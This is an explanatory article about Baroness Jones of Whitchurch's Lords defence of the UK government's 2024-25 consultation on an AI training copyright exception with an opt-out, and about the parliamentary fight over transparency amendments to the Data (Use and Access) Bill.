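# Baroness Jones of Whitchurch's defence of the UK government's AI and copyright consultation

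## The minister, the consultation and the law it proposed to change

Margaret Jones, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, is a Labour member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. As a junior minister from July 2024 to September 2025, she spoke for the government in the Lords on artificial intelligence and copyright. On 17 December 2024 the government opened a public consultation on the subject, in which it favoured changing the law to let AI developers copy protected works to train their models unless the rights holder had opted out. Artists and publishers campaigned against the idea through the first half of 2025, while Jones defended the consultation in the Lords. She argued that the proposals would serve creators, that legislation should wait for the full evidence, and that ministers had not decided the outcome. The consultation drew 11,520 responses, according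 to the Museums Association's *Government drops plans to introduce copyright exception for AI training* (2026), and in March 2026 the government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward.

### Jones's role in the government

Jones joined the Lords in 2006 after a career as a trade union official. According to UK Parliament's *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch*, she spoke for Labour there on culture, media and sport from 2010 to 2014, and on science, innovation and technology from October 2023 until the general election of July 2024. When Labour won, she became a government whip and a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the most junior rank of minister, at both the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Department for Business and Trade. She held all three posts from 9 July 2024 to 7 September 2025. Her official biography, the UK government's *Baroness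 Jones of Whitchurch*, gives the same dates.

Jones's listed responsibilities at the science department included online safety, digital markets and the National Data Library, but not copyright. The ministers who led on AI and copyright all sat in the House of Commons: Peter Kyle, the secretary of state for science; Chris Bryant, minister for data protection and telecoms, who also held a post at the culture department; and Feryal Clark, the minister for AI. Members of the Commons cannot speak in Lords debates, so the government needs a peer to answer there for each department, even on policies that other ministers lead. Jones did that job for copyright. Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, shows that on 3 June 2025 Bryant read out to the Commons an assurance she had given peers the day before. Her speeches are therefore better evidence of the government's position than of her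 own opinions.

### The law in late 2024

Copyright gives the rights holder of a book, song, photograph or news article the right to permit or forbid copying. To train an AI model, a developer normally copies huge amounts of text, pictures or sound, and software extracts patterns from them. Automated copying and analysis of this kind is called text and data mining. The UK government said in its consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that under UK law anyone who copies works to train a model needs a licence from the rights holders, which is permission usually given for payment, unless an exception applies. An exception lets people copy for a stated purpose without asking.

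The UK already had one exception for text and data mining, in section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. It covers only non-commercial research. Individual researchers and universities can rely on it, but a company that trains a model to sell access to it cannot.

On its face, then, the law required commercial developers in Britain to get permission to train on copyrighted works, but in practice the position was less clear. Some developers argued that other exceptions covered training, and the government thought one of these, for temporary copies such as those a web browser stores, might need clarifying. Rights holders rejected such arguments. A test case, Getty Images v Stability AI, was before the High Court, but the government expected the courts to take several years to settle the matter. UK copyright law also applied only to copying in the UK, so developers who trained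 a model abroad had no duty under UK law to the British owners of the works, and the government reported that the leading developers did train abroad. Many developers did not disclose what they had used, so owners often could not tell whether their works had been copied.

After a consultation in 2021, the previous Conservative government decided on a broad copyright exception that would cover commercial training and give owners no way to opt out, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). The government never brought the exception into force, and an attempt at a voluntary agreement between the two industries also failed.

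### What Jones had said before the consultation

In opposition, Jones had pressed for action. At the second reading of the digital markets bill in December 2023, she told peers that artists, publishers and broadcasters "need to be paid properly and fairly", according to Hansard's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*. The bill gave the competition regulator power to set conduct rules for the largest technology firms. In committee on 22 January 2024, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that would have let the regulator stop those firms from using copyright material without permission. He argued for it largely by citing the effect on publishers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

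Replying for Labour, Jones said that Clement-Jones was "tugging at all our hearts", but that she did not know whether his was the right amendment in the right place. She hoped that before the bill left the Lords, peers could agree wording to "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek" (Hansard, 2024). She thereby committed herself to stronger protection soon, but not to a particular form of it. The choice between licensing and an opt-out had not yet divided the House. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who would later lead the opposition to the government's plans, said in the same debate that the problem called for "an ability both to opt out and correct", along with a share of the proceeds.

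Kidron quoted the "long-overdue" phrase back at Jones in the debate of 2 June 2025 (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)) as proof that Labour had once thought the issue warranted immediate intervention. She left out Jones's doubt about the amendment, but the quotation is fair on the question of urgency.

Jones returned to the subject on 9 May 2024, this time about music. She cited the singer Randy Travis, who had recently released a song with AI-generated vocals nearly a decade after a near-fatal stroke, with his consent and his record label's involvement. Other people, she said, were using AI tools to imitate established artists without their permission or creative control. She asked how the government was involving musicians, artists and writers in deciding how to protect their work, and called the matter urgent. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister, answered that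 he was in regular touch with creative groups. But he warned, according to Hansard's *AI* (2024), that if any one country made rules, developers would move the work elsewhere. Seven months later the Labour government used much the same argument against a strict licensing law.

On 11 November 2024 Clement-Jones asked Jones, now the minister, to rule out any widening of the text and data mining exception and to promise a law requiring developers to keep records of their training material. She did neither. She had said at the outset that the aim was "the right balance" between AI innovation and protection for creators. She added that it was important to get the answer right, that the last government had failed to resolve the question, and that Bryant and Clark had held round tables with both industries. Later in the exchange she asked for "a little bit more space".

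Jones was more definite about the existing law, but less consistent. The Earl of Devon, a specialist in intellectual property litigation, asked whether the courts could resolve the problem. Jones replied that anyone copying protected work needed a licence unless an exception applied. She then immediately said that "the law does not yet apply equally to generative AI models", according to Hansard (2024). The two statements are hard to reconcile. If a licence is already compulsory, the law does apply to these models, and owners lack a means of enforcing it. If the law is unclear, she was too confident in her first statement. Peers would spend much of the following year debating that distinction, because the remedy is disclosure by developers under the first reading and a change to copyright law under the second.

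Eight days later she opened the second reading of the Data (Use and Access) Bill (the Data Bill), which contained nothing on copyright. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour colleague, asked whether owners whose work developers had copied automatically from websites would simply have to go to court. Jones said the government was developing an approach and would announce details in due course. She asked if that answered his point, and he put the question again. Kidron said peers were "a little confused about what the plan is". Jones promised to write to them with more detail and said that Clark and Bryant were looking at a proposal, according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024).

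### The consultation paper

Four weeks later, the science department, the culture department and the Intellectual Property Office jointly published the proposal as command paper CP 1205. It contained 47 questions, as Wilkins noted in *UK Government published consultation paper on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2025). The public had ten weeks to reply, until 25 February 2025. Some questions covered topics such as labels for AI-generated material and digital imitations of real people, but the argument that followed was about AI training.

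The UK government set itself three objectives for training:

- control: rights holders should be able to decide whether AI models use their work, to license it and to seek payment;
- access: developers should be able to train on large volumes of online material easily and lawfully;
- transparency: the rules should be clear, and developers should be more open about the works they use.

It then measured four options against them. Option 0 was to leave the law alone. Option 1 was to strengthen copyright so that training always required a licence. Option 2 was a broad data mining exception with few or no restrictions. Option 3 was an exception that let rights holders opt out, or "reserve their rights" in the government's phrase, with supporting measures to make developers disclose what they had used.

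The government preferred option 3, an exception with an opt-out. In the main paper it called this "the primary object of this consultation", and its first question asked respondents whether they agreed that this option was most likely to meet the objectives. The annex, the UK government's *Summary assessment of options*, stated the preference more directly, calling the exception "our preferred option for this consultation". Other passages in the main paper differ on how much had been decided. On legislation the government wrote, "We have not settled on the precise nature of that intervention". Under next steps it wrote, "We will use responses to shape how we implement our proposed approach", which reads as if it had already decided everything except the details. It also said it would not introduce the exception without effective transparency and a workable opt-out, a condition that Jones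 could later appeal to.

The government's case against the other options rested mostly on where developers would choose to train their models. It said that leaving the law alone would prolong the uncertainty for both sides. Compulsory licensing would give owners more control, but it might not produce more licences and would make Britain less competitive than the EU or the United States. The government also feared that developers might withhold some of the most capable models from British users. A broad exception would please developers but leave owners with no control and no payment, and it might breach the UK's international obligations. Option 3 resembled the EU's existing rule, but the government admitted that it did not know how far that rule had led to more licensing, the main benefit it was offering creators.

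### A photographer's website under the four options

If a photographer shows 2,000 pictures on a public website and a developer wants to train an image generator on them, the options differ over which of the two must act first.

| Option | Who must act | Payment to the photographer |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law alone | The developer should ask for a licence, but may dispute that it needs one. The photographer must then discover the copying and sue. | Only if the developer agrees to a licence or a court awards damages |
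| 1. Licensing in all cases | The developer must get an express licence first, even if it trains abroad and only sells its service in Britain. | Whatever the two agree; nothing if the developer leaves the pictures out |
| 2. Broad exception | Neither. The developer may copy the pictures without asking. | None |
| 3. Exception with an opt-out | The photographer must mark the website as off limits. The developer must check for the mark and disclose what it used. | Only if the photographer opts out and the developer then buys a licence |

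A photographer who does nothing therefore refuses permission under option 1 but grants it under option 3. The government replied that opting out would be easy and would put the photographer in a position to bargain. It gave the example of a news publisher that routinely reserves its rights and then sells licences to AI companies. It expected developers to use the exception mainly for other, "usually lower value", material.

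Marking a website to reserve rights was difficult. The most common tool was robots.txt, a file that asks automated programs to keep away from a site. The UK government acknowledged that this file blocks whole sites and cannot protect single works, and that it gave owners no satisfactory way to admit search engines while shutting out generative AI. A photographer might want to do that, since customers find photographers by searching. A developer could also find the photographer's pictures on someone else's site, such as a magazine's, if it had no such file. The government thought it might be desirable for a reservation to cover every copy of a work, which would oblige developers to look for the other copies, and it asked respondents what developers should do.

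In the annex, the UK government listed the opt-out as a direct set-up cost for small firms, in an industry where 93 per cent of firms have fewer than ten people. It thought larger businesses were more likely to gain from new licensing deals, while some smaller ones might benefit only from material that became free to use. It also listed a fall in revenue as a risk for firms that did not opt out, or that opted out without a system for selling licences. Yet in judging option 3 favourably, it assumed that rights holders' licensing income would not fall and that opting out would not be too burdensome. It had not quantified the costs or benefits, and hoped to get figures from the responses.

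## The artists' objections and her answers of February 2025

The government could claim to be helping creators only if creators could opt out easily, and artists and publishers said they could not. They also objected that copyright owners would have to refuse in advance instead of being asked, which better tools would not change.

### The case against an opt-out

On 18 December 2024, the day after the consultation opened, Kidron asked the Lords, "Should shopkeepers have to opt out of shoplifters?" The Conservative peer Lord Holmes reproduced her speech on his website. The comparison is weaker than it sounds as an argument about what the law should be, because Parliament already allows quotation and non-commercial research without permission, and copyright owners cannot opt out of those exceptions.

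The practical problem with an opt-out is owners who do nothing. In *BRAID Researchers' Response to the UK AI & Copyright Consultation*, Bryan-Kinns, Bunz and Collett cited a survey of more than 13,500 authors, 91 per cent of whom thought developers should ask permission before training on their work. They also cited evidence that few people use opt-outs when they have them. If both findings hold, developers could use the work of many authors who would have refused if asked. The survey came from the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for writers and so had an interest in the result, but 91 per cent is high enough that a majority would probably remain even after allowing for considerable bias.

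Even an artist who did opt out could not protect every copy of their work. Lord Freyberg, an independent peer with a background in the visual arts, gave an example in a debate on 30 January 2025 (republished from Hansard in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries*, 2025). A museum visitor photographs a painting and posts the picture on social media. The painter has opted out, but the platform's terms let developers train on whatever users upload. Freyberg also cited University of Glasgow research that put visual artists' median income at £12,500 a year, down 47 per cent since 2010. Few people on that income could pay someone to look for copies of their work.

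The UK government acknowledged that when a writer or performer has licensed work to a publisher, the publisher, rather than the creator, will often control whether to reserve the rights.

The tools for opting out were also poor. Owners could use a robots.txt file to block a whole website. They could also label each work or enter it in a register such as Spawning.AI's "Do Not Train" list, but no rule required developers to offer or support these labels and registers. Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, told peers in the January debate that more than 40 per cent of the top 100 English-language news websites blocked no AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. He argued that if those companies had not managed to block crawlers, a local paper or a freelancer would have no chance of doing so. His figure may include publishers who were willing to allow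 crawlers, so it is weak evidence that blocking them was difficult.

Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister who replied to the debate for the government, conceded that the available tools were "not good enough yet but coming along very fast". He repeated that ministers would not proceed until they were confident that rights holders of every size could use the tools.

Finally, opting out could not undo earlier copying. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, and a developer cannot simply delete one book from it afterwards. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), Kidron gave the example of a chatbot that can write the opening chapter of a Stephen King novel on request. She said such a system must have absorbed one of his novels. If King opted out now, he might keep his books out of the next model, but the existing one would still imitate him. Holmes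 used the phrase "once in, forever in" for the same problem with faces and voices.

### The case for an exception

Ministers replied that copyright owners had already lost the control they wanted to keep. Vallance said in January that artists held the copyright in their work but often could not in practice control its use or get paid for it, and that new and solo artists were often the worst placed. He rejected the charge of theft and said the government's aim was to give artists more control.

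Developers complained that legal risk held back innovation in Britain. The UK government argued that the largest developers could train abroad, which put small British firms that could not at a disadvantage. Singapore has an explicit copyright exception for data mining, and developers in the United States can rely on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case.

Matt Clifford, whom ministers had commissioned to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan, recommended in January 2025 that Britain make its data mining rules "at least as competitive as the EU". AOP's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* reports his recommendation and the reply of the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, an alliance of creative and news organisations. The coalition said the only uncertainty was who had used its members' work and how they had obtained it.

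Camrose, by then in opposition, also raised the problem of enforcement in the January debate. He told peers that owners can enforce copyright only if they know someone has infringed it, and that developers can train in any country without disclosing their sources. He feared that a strict but unenforceable law would give creators false confidence.

An opt-out has the same problem, because a developer that trains abroad does not have to respect a reservation made under UK law. The government's preferred option would therefore give British creators enforceable control only if developers moved their training to Britain, and would bring them money only if those developers then bought licences. Lord Foster of Bath, the Liberal Democrat who had called the January debate, asked whether developers had given any assurance that they would, but Vallance did not answer.

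Clement-Jones argued that a licensing market already existed without any exception, citing OpenAI's deals with News Corp, Axel Springer, the Atlantic and Reuters. But these are large organisations, and an illustrator working alone has much less to bargain with. Neither side had good figures. Foster and Black complained that the government had made little or no assessment of the impact on creators. Vallance pointed to the annex to the consultation paper, which an independent committee had rated green even though it lacked costings.

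Vallance, not Jones, made most of the government's case in the Lords that winter. He gave the House the written statement that launched the consultation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024), and replied to Kidron the next day. When she asked whether creators were right to call the copying theft, he said it was "unclear what the rights are". He also took questions on Clifford's plan on 16 January, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) records. When Clement-Jones accused the government of having "stacked the cards" in the consultation, Vallance restated its three objectives and invited peers to a briefing.

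### Make It Fair and the silent album

On 25 February 2025, the last day for responses to the consultation, almost every national daily newspaper in Britain gave its front page to the same protest, under the slogan "Make it Fair". Nation.Cymru reported that the News Media Association, which represents news publishers, organised it with the backing of the Society of Editors. Printweek's *'Tech giants should not profit from stolen content'* also lists the PPA, for magazine publishers, and the BPI, for record companies, among the supporters. The British Copyright Council took part as a member of the Creative Rights in AI Coalition.

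The organisers said in their launch announcement that hundreds of news titles were taking part (CEPIC, *Make It Fair*, 2025). The Sun, The Times, the Daily Mail and the Daily Mirror carried the cover, and The Independent, which has no print edition, gave its homepage over to the campaign. The Financial Times and the Racing Post were among the few to keep their own front pages (Maher, *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition*, 2025), but the Financial Times's policy chief had told Parliament earlier that month that the proposals would be "a huge mistake".

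According to the cover, ministers wanted to change the law so that big technology platforms could use British creative work "without our permission or payment". A printed code linked to a page where people could write to their MP. Owen Meredith, the association's chief executive, asked the government to affirm that existing copyright law applied to AI and to make developers disclose what they used. He did not ask for a ban on training. News Corp, which owns The Sun and The Times, was already selling licences to OpenAI.

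The cover wording, which ALPSP's *Make it Fair* reproduces, left out the opt-out. It was accurate for owners who took no action, but someone who read only the cover would not have learned that owners could refuse. An editorial in The Sun mentioned the opt-out but said that owners would have to use it for every piece of content they made. The government had proposed no such rule, and a publisher could already block crawlers from its whole website with one file.

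Musicians released a protest album, *Is This What We Want?*, on the same day. It consists of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces, representing the effect the musicians expected on their livelihoods, according to Hot Press' *Kate Bush and Annie Lennox among 1000 UK musicians on silent album* (2025). More than 1,000 musicians, including Damon Albarn and Hans Zimmer, put their names to it. The titles of its 12 tracks form the sentence "The British Government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI ...", and the proceeds went to the charity Help Musicians, as The Needle Drop's *1,000 artists release silent protest album against AI* reported.

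The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had the idea for the album, had also gathered more than 37,000 signatures from creators and creative organisations, including Paul McCartney's, for an open statement against unlicensed training. Clement-Jones cited the statement in January as a response to the government's plans. But Holmes gave the same total in his account of the debate of 18 December, one day after the consultation opened. Most signatories had therefore probably signed before they could read the opt-out proposal, and were objecting to unlicensed training in general.

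The campaign continued after the deadline. On 13 May the campaigners held a reception in Parliament, sponsored by the MP James Frith, according to the British Copyright Council's *BCC Make it Fair Campaign Rally of Parliament*.

### Jones at the despatch box on 27 February

Two days after the front pages, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and author, asked Jones in an oral question for an initial assessment of the scale and balance of the consultation responses. Jones said that over 11,500 had arrived and that the priority now was to analyse them. She said a fuller breakdown of who had replied would follow with the government's proposals (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

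Chakrabarti then asked whether artists' intellectual property mattered as much as that of technology companies. Jones said that the government wanted to act now to give creators more control over their works, more transparency about how others used them, and the ability to be paid. "That is exactly what the proposals in our consultation aim to achieve," she said. She described the aims accurately, and opponents shared them, but they doubted that an opt-out would achieve them, and she did not explain how it would.

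She added that the matter was complicated because AI could also help the creative industries grow, and that 38 per cent of creative businesses were already using it. Vallance and Camrose had both used the figure in January. It measures only the use of AI tools, and a design studio can use an image generator and still object to how its developer obtained the training images. The figure would rebut a claim that creative firms were hostile to technology, but Foster, for one, had already rejected that claim in January, when he said they were early adopters of AI. Lord Brennan of Canton, a Labour peer, drew a similar distinction during the exchange. He said musicians had long used AI "as a servant, not a master", and asked her to encourage companies that paid creators. Jones agreed that those were the standards the government wanted.

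The Earl of Clancarty, an independent peer, asked why artists should have to give up something they already owned, and said, "This is not about balance; it is about rights." Jones replied that he was right and that the government was trying to uphold those rights, but that other sectors needed to grow too. Her concession is hard to reconcile with the preferred option, which would take the right to refuse from any owner who had not opted out. She did not argue, as Vallance more or less had in January, that the right was worth little while nobody could enforce it.

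Viscount Colville of Culross, also an independent, asked how creators would find out that developers had copied their work, given that the government intended to remove Kidron's transparency amendments from the Data Bill. Jones accepted that developers needed to disclose more, but thought it premature to commit to particular legislation before analysing the responses. Camrose asked about digital watermarks, which are marks embedded in a file for software to detect. Jones called them "one solution that we are considering". She had no view yet on whether there should be a single standard and hoped the consultation would offer guidance. It was reasonable to leave this open, as the responses were only two days old.

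Jones had less excuse for putting off an answer about past copying, which three peers raised. Chakrabarti asked whether the government would help creators get restitution for work companies had already taken, and Jones did not respond to this. Foster asked whether it would help them if the current court cases were decided in their favour. Jones replied that the area was complicated and needed "a holistic approach", and that peers should await the consultation's outcome. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, suggested a universal basic income for the creative sector as compensation. Jones replied that she hoped Bennett had submitted the idea to the consultation.

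All four of the government's options concerned the rules for future training, so the consultation was unlikely to settle who should pay for past use of creators' work. Clark gave a plainer answer two months later, in reply to a written question about compensation for historic use. She restated the rule that copying needs a licence or an exception and said that mechanisms for redress existed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Her answer left creators with their existing remedies, and she stated the law more firmly than Vallance had in December.

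Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, a Conservative, raised the complaint that Kyle, the science secretary, met technology companies more readily than creative businesses. He asked Jones to publish the list of Kyle's meetings early. She declined, saying it would appear "in the normal way". She said other ministers had held round tables with both industries and Kyle was open to meeting the creative sector. Kyle had held a round table with the sector himself by 9 April, as Clark told an MP in Parallel Parliament's *Copyright* (2025).

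The last question came from Lord Pannick, an independent peer and barrister, who asked whether the United States government had made any formal or informal representations on the subject. Jones replied that to her knowledge it had made none, and that she was sure any such discussions would quickly become public. In June, a peer asked her what weight ministers had given to American concerns in resisting Kidron's amendments, and Lord Dobbs, a Conservative, said he had asked almost the same question two days earlier, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025).

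## Why she opposed adding transparency duties to the Data Bill

Jones had told peers in February that it was premature to commit to legislation. From May she had to defend that position against specific proposals, as Kidron repeatedly tried to add a transparency duty to the Data Bill. The duty would have required AI developers to disclose which works they trained on and how they obtained them. Peers voted for a version of it five times between January and June 2025, and each time the government used its Commons majority to overturn the vote.

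### How Kidron's amendments narrowed

The first version was the broadest. Kidron explained it to MPs clause by clause in *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*. Companies that ran crawlers or general-purpose AI models would have had to comply with UK copyright law if they served the British market, wherever they did the training. They would have had to name their crawlers, use separate ones for search and AI training so that copyright owners could refuse only the training crawlers, and disclose enough for owners to find individual works. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, could have fined them, and owners could have sued.

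Peers passed this package in January by 145 votes to 126, according to Press Gazette's *Lords amendments offer AI copyright protection for publishers* (2025). Vallance, replying for the government, said it would be premature to legislate without evidence on impact and enforcement. Kidron complained that most Conservatives were failing to act. The government removed the package in a Commons committee in March, and in May MPs voted by 287 to 88 against a Liberal Democrat attempt to restore it, as Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright* reported. They replaced it with two clauses requiring the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright within 12 months.

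The Bill then entered ping-pong, passing between the two Houses until both agreed its wording. On 12 May Kidron proposed a shorter version, Amendment 49B, which UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* prints in full. Ministers would have had to lay draft regulations before Parliament within 12 months of the Bill becoming law. The regulations would have required developers to publish information about their training data and give copyright owners a way to identify every work of theirs in it. Ministers could have set lighter rules for small companies. This time the Conservative front bench supported Kidron, and the vote was 272 to 125.

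MPs rejected 49B on 14 May, according to TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025), and Kidron moved the deadline back. Amendment 49D would have required draft regulations within six months of the government's report and let ministers decide whether to include enforcement. It passed on 19 May by 289 votes to 118, according to UK Parliament, although Global Legal Post's *House of Lords demands more protection for copyright holders against AI* gives 287 votes in favour.

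MPs rejected 49D on 22 May. The only formal reason they gave for refusing both amendments was that each "would involve charges on public funds". The Commons has the final say over public spending, a right called financial privilege, and when it relies on that right it does not have to argue the merits. Jones's speeches therefore explain the government's objections better than the official reasons do.

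Amendment 49F, the version of 2 June, would have placed duties on the government rather than directly on developers. Within three months of the report, the science secretary would have had to make a statement to the Commons on how much infringement was taking place and whether existing powers were adequate. The government would also have had to publish a draft transparency bill that day, which Parliament could later have changed or refused. Peers passed the amendment by 242 votes to 116, and UK Parliament lists 95 Conservatives and seven Labour members in the majority. MPs rejected it the next day by 317 to 185, according to Vaz (2025), a Labour MP. This time they objected to the substance, saying that the promised report and impact assessment made the statement unnecessary and that it was not appropriate to require draft legislation within three months of publishing them.

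By June, Kidron had conceded a great deal on timing, but every version of her amendment would still have given owners enough detail to identify the use of their own works.

### Jones's reasons and the replies

Jones's main reason was that the government could not settle transparency separately from other issues. On 12 May she warned of "piecemeal" legislation, according to the BBC's *Peers demand more protection from AI for creatives*. A week later she told peers that ministers also had to consider licensing, payment, technical tools and enforcement. She objected to "jumping straight from reporting on four things to regulating one thing", according to Parallel Parliament, and said regulating one subject early would limit the choices on the others.

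In the same debate, however, she said that transparency was essential to licensing and licensing was essential to payment, which implies that disclosure comes first. Peers had already argued on 12 May that owners would need to know what developers had used, whether the law eventually required owners to opt out or developers to ask permission. Jones's argument worked better against 49B, which set a deadline without regard to the government's report, than against 49D, which waited for it. But even 49D would have settled in advance the disputed question of how much detail developers must disclose. The government might have concluded from its evidence that they need publish only a summary of their sources, and the amendment would have ruled that out.

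She also said there was "currently no body with the skills and resources" to enforce the duty, and that ministers could not give the job to "the first regulator that comes to mind". Kidron had proposed the Information Commissioner, whose office had consulted in 2024 on the copying of websites for AI training. Kidron thought the cost of extra capacity was small compared with an industry worth £126 billion. Lord Vaizey, a Conservative and former culture minister, suggested the communications regulator, Ofcom. Jones was right that someone would have to work out the funding and powers, but amendment 49D left that to ministers and gave them up to 18 months. She replied that ministers would still have to decide who enforced the rules and how, whether the amendment said "must" or "may".

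Her technical objection was that much online material lacks clear metadata, the attached information that identifies a work and its owner. She doubted that developers could provide a way to identify individual works. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer who had founded two AI companies, supported her by calculating that, at one second per item, establishing the copyright status of a billion-item training set would take 31 years and eight months (Hansard, republished by Westminster Brief).

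His arithmetic is correct, but he assumes that a developer checks one item at a time and must establish who owns everything. 49B would have required developers to give owners a way to find their own works, which is a different task. Freyberg answered that LAION, a public dataset, already catalogued more than 5 billion images, and that companies ran services to search it for particular owners' pictures. He overstated the case by calling this irrefutable, because a search by web address would miss a copy on someone else's site, and a method that works for pictures may not work for books or music. 49B in effect demanded that developers identify every work in their training data. They probably could not have done that in 2025, but they could have let owners search at least some of it.

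Jones also said that the cost to AI firms was unknown and that British companies might hesitate to offer services in the UK. Tarassenko cited a survey of 500 developers and investors by the pollster JL Partners, in which 66 per cent said projects would move abroad if British data laws were stricter than those elsewhere. The respondents had an interest in saying so, and the question was about data laws in general. A firm that moved abroad would still have been subject to Kidron's duty unless it also gave up its British users, because the duty applied to any service with a significant number of them. Kidron said that a developer with licences could disclose its sources easily, since it would already have the paperwork. Jones had a reasonable case for an impact assessment because the cost to AI firms was still unknown, but nobody had measured what a year's delay would cost creators either.

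Jones argued most often that legislation would prejudge the consultation. On 2 June she asked what peers would say to the 11,500 people who had replied if Parliament had already legislated the outcome. Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) also gives Kidron's answer that most of them were creators, who would be very happy if the government acted at once. Their numbers don't settle the matter, because a few replies from engineers might have shown that a particular duty was unworkable. But Jones had already told peers that there should be greater transparency, so the replies could mainly affect its form. Under 49F, the government would also have read all the replies before drafting anything.

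Kidron complained that ministers "do not like the comprehensive one, but this one is not comprehensive enough". The two objections are compatible, since a text can require too much detail about disclosure and still leave out licensing. Her stronger complaint was that ministers had drafted no transparency duty of their own, so she could not tell what they would accept. Lord Rooker, a Labour peer who had been a minister in both Houses, said he had never sent back nothing. Lord Forsyth of Drumlean, a Conservative, made the same point to Jones, who replied that she had already made compromises.

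Her objections about timing were also in tension. She called legislation premature, but she also told peers that Kidron's amendment of 19 May would not take effect for 18 months and so offered no instant solution. Kidron later described that amendment as a power for ministers to regulate as they chose, but its text said that they "must" make regulations, which is a duty.

### Unchanged law and the "morally right" statement

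Some of Jones's opponents accused the Bill itself of weakening copyright. Black told peers on 12 May that leaving it unamended was "legalising theft". Jones replied that the Bill contained no opt-out and gave ministers no power to create one. A week later she said of the existing protection, "That is the law now and it will be the law tomorrow." Bryant told MPs on 3 June that "not a single word of copyright law" would change, according to Westminster Brief. Jones and Bryant were right that the Bill did not weaken copyright. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who spoke for Kidron's amendment, agreed that the Bill did not actively harm creators, according to Parallel Parliament. He thought creators distrusted ministers' reassurances because the consultation had "preferred the wrong option".

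Jones's assurance did not address Kidron's argument. Kidron wanted copyright owners to be able to enforce the existing law, not to change it, and said that "what you cannot see you cannot enforce". Jones had accepted much of this on 12 May, when she said that copyright law was not broken and that "at the heart of this is the question of enforcement". That statement agreed with one of the two conflicting accounts of the law she had given in November 2024, but by 4 June she was again calling the law "complex and disputed". Her assurance also covered only this Bill, not any change that might follow the consultation.

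In February Jones had spoken of giving creators the ability to be paid. On 12 May she went further, saying it was "morally right" that creators should license their work and be paid for its use. Taken literally, that would have ruled out the government's own preferred option, but she did not attach a policy to the statement. She said the government wanted more licensing, then turned to the burdens that Kidron's amendment would place on business. She had committed to a principle but left the government free to pursue it by almost any means, including without legislation.

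### What the government conceded

Jones said repeatedly that the government had compromised. It had, mostly on what it would study and how soon it would publish.

| Commitment | When the government made it | Legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| An economic impact assessment of each of the four consultation options, including the effect on individuals and small firms | Before 12 May | Yes |
| A report considering the four options, with proposals on technical standards, developers' access to data, disclosure and licensing | Before 12 May | Yes |
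| Coverage in the report of enforcement and of models trained abroad | 2 June | Yes |
| Publication of both documents within nine months of the Bill becoming law, instead of 12 | 2 June | Yes |
| A progress statement to Parliament within six months, unless both documents were already out | 2 June | Yes |
| Technical working groups of creative and AI experts | May | No |
| A cross-party working group of parliamentarians | June | No |

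The two added topics were useful, since a report that ignored training abroad would have missed much of the problem. Kidron welcomed the changes of 2 June but said that they did "not add up to a real change" and that she had first heard of them in the debate. She had a point, because the government could meet all these commitments without requiring a developer to disclose anything. However, it did have to publish proposals about disclosure by a fixed date, which it had not been required to do when the Bill began.

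### The collapse warning and the end of the dispute

On 4 June peers had to decide whether to insist on 49F after the Commons rejected it. If each House insists on its own position and neither offers an alternative, the bill falls. Jones told peers they were choosing "whether they want the entire Bill to fall" if the government would not accept the amendment. She listed what the country would lose, including a process to preserve data for bereaved parents, new offences on intimate deepfake images, £10 billion of economic growth and 140,000 hours of NHS time a year.

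Kidron replied that the Commons could accept her amendment, propose its own wording, or insist on rejection and end the Bill, according to Parallel Parliament. She promised to accept the Commons' decision and not to press the case again. Lord Wallace of Tankerness, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness O'Loan, an independent, each asked Jones to confirm that a vote for Kidron would not in itself end the Bill. Jones did not confirm this, and answered that the elected House must prevail. Lord Watson of Wyre Forest, a Labour peer, asked which minister would take responsibility if the Commons chose to collapse the Bill, and Jones did not name one.

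There was some risk of losing the Bill, since the Commons could have insisted too. But the government controlled the Commons and would have made that decision, so Jones was wrong to present it as the peers' choice. The peers insisted by 221 votes to 116, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records, and the Bill survived. On 10 June MPs rejected 49F again but proposed other amendments in its place, according to Westminster Brief. Jones had offered the same amendments on 4 June, to put her promises of 2 June into law, so the extra vote won Kidron no new legal duty.

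When the Bill came back on 11 June, Kidron did not intend to vote, as she had promised. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, an independent peer and composer, proposed a different amendment, 49U, to the 1988 copyright act. It would have required AI firms to state publicly which works they had used and how they had got them, unless they had agreed a licence with the owner. Owners would have enforced this themselves in the courts, so it needed no regulator and, Berkeley argued, no public money. That met two of the government's earlier objections but put small creators at some disadvantage, because they can seldom afford to sue. Jones assured him that the government's plan would give copyright holders "as much protection and support as possible", but said the government still could not prejudge the consultation.

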